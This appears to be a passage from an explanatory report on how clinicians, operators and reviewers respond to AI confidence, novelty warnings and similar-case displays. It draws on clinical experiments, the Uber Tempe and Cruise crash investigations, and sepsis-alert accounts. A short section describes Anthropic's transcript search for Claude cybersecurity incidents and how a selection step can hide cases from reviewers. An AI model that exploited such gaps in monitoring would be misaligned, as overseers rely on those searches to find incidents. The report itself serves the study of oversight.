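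How people used the probabilities helps to explain the loss. They were more likely to switch to the model's top answer when it had a much higher probability than their own. When they kept a diagnosis that differed from the model's top answer, it was usually one that the model ranked second or third. This is sensible when the model's confidence is low, but a confident error gives the right answer a very low probability, such as the 3% that an operator who suspects a leak would see beside "stop".

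Experts changed their answers less often than beginners, but they did not ignore the model. The researchers used the speed of a diagnosis as a stand-in for confidence. When the most experienced doctors disagreed with the model's top answer, they switched to another diagnosis about 54% of the time if they were unsure and 30% if they were confident. This group had only 15 people, so the 30% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 45%.

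Tschandl and colleagues intended the faulty advice to imitate what may happen when a model is given images outside its training data, but the lesions were ordinary ones that doctors could recognise. The researchers also tested the model on photographs that patients had taken themselves, including poor-quality images and kinds of lesion missing from its training data, and its accuracy fell from 76.2% to 53.9%. They left out the unfamiliar images when they asked people to review the model's advice on patients' photographs, so this part of the study does not show whether doctors would have caught the extra errors.

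### What clinicians do with similar cases

Researchers can learn more about how precedents affect a decision by watching clinicians use them. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 11 physicians and three medical students to think aloud while classifying single heartbeats as normal or as one of three kinds of irregular beat. The heartbeats were shown on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

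One display showed the model's answer, its probability and highlights on the parts of the trace that most influenced the answer. The other gave the most common label among the 50 nearest past heartbeats as its answer. It also showed a chart of those labels and let users overlay the traces to compare them. Participants saw 12 heartbeats with each display, and the answer was wrong for four of them.

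| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and highlights | 64% | 73% |
| Nearest past heartbeats | 70% | 48% |

With the first display, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Seeing past heartbeats helped them tell the two apart, raising d′ from about −0.3 to 0.6. However, each figure for wrong answers comes from only 56 judgements, and the wrong answers may not have been equally convincing under both displays. Participants who did not agree often had not found the right answer either. Many wanted more information about the patient before deciding, which may be the right response for a reviewer.

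Participants' recorded comments show how the first display misled them. Seven of the 14 leaned towards the right answer, saw the model's wrong one and then found reasons to accept it. One physician began to call a heartbeat abnormal, noticed that the model had labelled it normal, and started listing its normal features. When participants saw past heartbeats, they could compare the labels instead. One participant rejected the majority label, "normal", because the heartbeats with another label looked more like the patient's.

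Comparing a case with its neighbours works when the neighbours disagree or look wrong. Participants could also stretch or compress a heartbeat to see whether the model's answer changed, but they usually didn't when the neighbours all matched. The leaking pump's neighbours would all match too, so an operator might see no reason to check further.

Rare heartbeats were the closest the study came to testing unfamiliar cases. One irregular type made up only 2.7% of the training data, and its neighbours were sometimes poor matches. The poor matches confused participants, but none realised that the model had been trained on too few examples until the researchers explained it afterwards. The display ranked the neighbours but didn't show their distances, because the designers thought the distances would mean nothing to users. A message such as "few similar heartbeats on record" might have been easier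 to understand than distances.

*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which 12 pathologists used similar images to help them grade prostate cancer. No model recommended a diagnosis. Each pathologist examined six images on which other pathologists had disagreed, three with an ordinary list of similar images and three with a tool called SMILY. SMILY let them search on part of an image, ask for more images like a chosen example, or move a slider to find more of a feature such as fused glands.

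All 12 pathologists preferred SMILY to the ordinary list. They rated its capability at 6.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.7 for the list, and said they would be far more likely to use it at work. Cai and colleagues found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy, but with only 36 diagnoses per tool, the study could easily have missed even a 20-point difference in accuracy. The study shows that a search tool can increase users' trust, but it doesn't show that the extra trust is justified.

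The logs recorded pathologists going through an average of 2.6 further pages of results with the ordinary list and 0.4 with SMILY, where they refined the search instead. When surprising images appeared, some wondered whether they had missed something. They tested this by cropping out the feature they thought had misled the search and running it again. An operator could do something similar by searching on pressure alone.

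The same control could also strengthen a mistaken belief. Some pathologists felt reassured when each refinement brought up more images that supported their diagnosis, even though they had steered the search toward it. Cai and colleagues found no sign that this made decisions worse, but they warn of confirmation bias and suggest that the software could point out searches the user has not yet tried.

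### Counting the same evidence twice

Even experts who take a model's advice seriously can combine it badly with their own judgement. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the chance that past patients had various chest conditions. Two of the researchers also worked on the fact-checking experiment. Every radiologist saw the X-ray. Depending on the set-up, they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

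The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, which made them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not use, made the radiologists more accurate.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues model how a radiologist combines two sources of evidence:

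log(p / (1 − p)) = d log(h / (1 − h)) + b log R

Here h is the radiologist's estimate of the chance of disease from their own reading, and p is their estimate after seeing the AI's output. R is how many times more likely that output is if the disease is present than if it is absent. The weights on the two sources are d and b. An ideal radiologist would set both weights to 1 and calculate R after allowing for what they had already seen in the X-ray.

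The radiologists gave the AI too little weight (b was less than d). They also treated its output as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and thinks there is a 75% chance of disease, or odds of 3 to 1. The AI's output, taken alone, also favours disease by 3 to 1. If the two are independent, the odds become 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the AI was responding to the same shadow, its output adds no information and the probability of disease is still 75%. A radiologist who gave the AI half weight would estimate 84%, which is still too high.

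According to the model, the harm comes from counting the shared evidence twice, since giving the AI too little weight would only waste some of its benefit. An operator at the waterworks could make this mistake by checking that vibration and temperature are normal, then taking "continue, 97%" as further reassurance when the AI used the same two readings. The sound of a hissing seal would be new evidence, like the clinical history.

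The results from the radiologists and the nurses may seem to conflict because they cover different kinds of cases. The finding that confident predictions help radiologists is an average over ordinary cases, where such predictions are mostly right. Morey and colleagues looked separately at the nurses' results on the most misleading cases.

### What past patients and small groups can show

Researchers can show clinicians past cases that a model got wrong without putting patients at risk. This is a good way to find out whether a display can mislead people, but a poor way to estimate how often it will mislead them at work, because the studies include far more errors than usual. A quarter of the diagnoses were wrong in the study by Gaube and colleagues, as were a third of the answers in the ECG study. Doctors at work can also examine the patient again or order a test, but they may have less time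 and more distractions.

Small groups of experts are useful for discovering how people reason, such as the physicians who talked themselves into a wrong answer, but much less useful for showing that experts are safe from such mistakes. Even if all 12 licensed nurses had rejected the same misleading prediction, the share of such nurses who would accept it could still be as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

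Researchers could also use past cases to test novel inputs. They could leave one category out of training, such as one of the seven skin diagnoses, as Tao and Jiang did with network attacks. Dermatologists could then review the model's confident errors on the omitted diagnosis. The condition would be new to the model but familiar to the doctors, so the test could show whether they trust their own knowledge over the model's confidence. A disease also new to the doctors would be harder to test because the archive would have no confirmed cases of it.

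## Accidents and deployed systems

A model's wrong judgement in a moving car or a busy emergency department can lead to action within seconds, leaving less time for review than a clinician might have in an experiment on past cases. Official investigations and first-hand accounts describe some of these errors in detail. None of the accounts below gives the system's confidence at the moment of the error, so the mistakes these systems acted on may not have been confident errors.

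### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in emergencies. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the labels the software gave the woman after first detecting her.

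| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
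| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It relied on the label instead, predicting that a vehicle or bicycle would follow the traffic in its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. The design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only if it had consistently tracked the person as a pedestrian.

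The car's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding the woman would have required harder braking than the design permitted. The software held off braking for one second, which allowed time to rule out a false alarm and for the operator to take over, but it did not alert the operator during that second. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

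Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators said they routinely met pedestrians crossing mid-road, and their training covered such encounters. A novelty score based on past drives might therefore have rated the pedestrian in this accident as familiar. The software's label for unknown objects, "other", was a rough novelty warning, but the software treated these objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

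A confidence figure for the label could also have been misleading, because "bicycle" was nearly right 2.5 seconds before impact and the serious error was in the predicted path. A search for similar past cases might have returned cyclists riding along the lane, which would have supported the wrong prediction.

An alarm for repeated label changes looks more promising. The label had already changed twice by 4.2 seconds before impact, and on the NTSB's figures, hard braking that began about 2 seconds before impact would have stopped the car in time. The operator would therefore have had about 2.2 seconds to react. Drivers typically need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so the alarm might have saved the woman, but only if the operator reacted quickly. The alarm would also have had to be a sound, because from 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact the operator was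 looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show.

Such an alarm might also go off often for harmless objects. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. The investigators did not measure how often labels changed on uneventful trips.

The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, which did not depend on the operator but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with that braking active. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

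After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's braking system switched on, preserved an object's tracking history when its label changed, and accounted for pedestrians crossing mid-road. It also put a second operator in each car and installed a camera system that alerts operators who look away for several seconds.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. The investigators cited research that found people are worse at detecting a system's failures when failures are rare. An operator at the waterworks who has seen hundreds of healthy pumps would face the same difficulty.

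### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. The following January, Cruise (2024) released a report by its lawyers and a partly redacted technical review it had commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent.

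According to the review, the software misjudged where the car had hit her. Just before impact, the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but after a side impact it was designed to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the software rejected the spot as a stopping place.

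The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped only after the software detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others. Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, also attributes the movement to the misread collision. According to the filing, the software could make a car pull over after other collisions when it should stay still.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) used the company's reports to reconstruct what the remote staff did. Nobody was in the car, and its first stop lasted about 0.05 seconds. The staff connected to its video and audio within five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving again, so no reviewer had time to act before it drove on. Confidence displays, novelty warnings and comparison cases cannot help unless the system waits long enough for someone to use them.

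Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from the remote staff before moving again. It had tracked a pedestrian in the next lane, lost track of her, and then hit something. Cruise's technical review also concludes that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

Under Koopman's rule, the car would stay still by default, and a display could then help the remote staff decide what to do. They might have seen the woman's feet and lower legs, which were visible to the left side camera throughout. However, a stationary car can block traffic, and Cruise's cars had already caused congestion and obstructed emergency crews.

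The rule would also have to apply after any collision that might involve a person, however sure the software was about what had happened. If the car waited only when its confidence was low, it would still have driven forward when it was confident that the collision was a side impact. Confidence that the object was a pedestrian would not have helped either, because the software already responded to a collision with any object other than a vehicle as if it had hit a person, and its mistake was about her position.

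The two analyses differ more over whether the car could have avoided hitting her at all. The technical review says a reasonable human driver probably could not have. Koopman points to the review's calculation that the car would have missed her if it had started braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. He also thinks a pedestrian stranded in the next lane should have been an earlier warning sign.

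People later missed the dragging even when they watched a recording of it. The morning after the crash, Cruise staff played the full video for the San Francisco mayor's transportation adviser over an unreliable connection and waited for questions. According to the Cruise vice president who attended, the adviser noticed that the car had moved again but did not ask about the dragging. The vice president did not notice the dragging herself. People can miss crucial evidence in a display if nothing directs them to it.

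### Sepsis alerts and nurses' accounts

Hospital staff usually have more time to question a model, but an alert can trigger a protocol that makes questioning it harder. *AI enters the exam room* (Scientific American, February 2026) describes an alert that Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, faced a few years earlier. An elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

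Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys weren't keeping up, and he feared the extra fluid would end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the order because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

It is unclear from the account whether the woman had sepsis. The alert may have been right while the standard treatment was wrong for her. A high confidence figure would then have strengthened the case for fluids without addressing the risk to her lungs. A novelty warning might have helped if dialysis patients were rare in the training data. Similar past cases could have been more useful, but only if the search accounted for kidney function and the display showed how those patients had responded to fluids.

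Hospitals across the United States adopted the best-known sepsis model, which was made by Epic, a health technology company. According to Scientific American, later evaluations found it substantially less accurate than its marketing had suggested. Epic says that the model improved patients' outcomes in hospital studies and that a second version performs better.

A sepsis model can raise false alerts or miss patients who have sepsis. Suppose it monitors 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis, and flags 30 of those 50 along with 120 patients who do not have it. Nurses must respond to 150 alerts, of which one in five is correct. A confidence figure or a similar past case beside each alert might help them tell which ones are correct. But the 20 missed patients trigger no alert, so nurses would see neither aid for them unless the software also displayed it for patients it had not flagged. The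 pumps with failing seals are missed in the same way, because under the 90% rule they never reach the operator.

Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimates that about half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false. By his estimate, they are right more often than the hypothetical pump warning, which was right in 30 of 79 cases. Yet Mitchell says his colleagues have trouble trusting them. Hospital policy requires staff to assess every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. An alert's value therefore depends on both how often it is right and what else the reviewer could be doing.

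Other alerts gave nurses too little information to act on. In 2023, UC Davis Health in California began testing the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, says its alerts reported changes in vital signs without specifics, and that she often checked them and found nothing. The hospital dropped the device after about a year, saying its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

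Managers had told nurses that the BioButton could help detect strokes caused by bleeding in the brain. Beebe objected that the early signs include slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking up, none of which the device measured. Changes in heart rate, temperature or breathing would come late, so a patient in the early stages of a stroke could have ordinary readings, and a novelty score based on those readings would be low.

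Suchi Saria, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks alerts should show the signals that triggered them. That would address Beebe's complaint about vague alerts, but someone would still have to explain to nurses which important signs the device cannot measure.

### Language-model incidents that a search missed

Reviewers can also miss errors because they never see the relevant records. In 2026, Anthropic looked for cybersecurity incidents involving its Claude models, but its first search left out some of the relevant records. When it later checked those records, it found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early Claude Opus 4.6.

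Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and an initial scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. This search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring about incidents of the same kind but weaker evidence about incidents that might look different. As with the network attacks in Tao and Jiang's tests, the reviewer can judge only the cases that the selection method passes on.

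### What these cases can establish

A case report can prove that a type of failure happens and explain how. The crash in Tempe shows that a system can detect a person for more than five seconds and still fail to predict her path. The explanation also gives engineers something specific to fix, such as the lost tracking history.

It is harder to tell whether any of these systems was highly confident, because a system that always acts on its top answer may behave the same way at 40% confidence as at 97%. The software in Tempe kept changing its label, which suggests its scores may have been close together. If three labels scored 36%, 34% and 30%, for example, a small change could put a different one on top. A low-confidence warning might have worked there. Cruise's software settled on one wrong answer, which looks more like a confident error, but the published account gives no confidence figure.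 The documented high-confidence errors come from the tests and experiments, where researchers recorded the model's confidence.

A few cases also can't show how often such failures happen. Cruise described the San Francisco crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. One event in five million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate from about one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million. An injury count also doesn't measure how often the software misread collisions that hurt nobody.

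Press accounts are even less suitable for counting. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* also covers Hart's experience, so a tally of articles could count it twice. Hart's case became known because he noticed the danger and refused the order. If a nurse follows a bad alert without realising it is wrong, as many participants did with misleading predictions in the Ohio State experiment, the error may go unreported.

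Case reports also cannot establish that an aid would have prevented the harm. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, newer software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber's engineers had already studied the crash by then, and the simulation could not show how the operator would have responded to an earlier alarm. To test the alarm that sounds when an object's label keeps changing, researchers could put distracted drivers in a simulator and repeat the car's approach to the pedestrian with and without the alarm. They would need to include many harmless trips on which the alarm also sounds, because drivers who have heard several false alarms may not look up for the real one.
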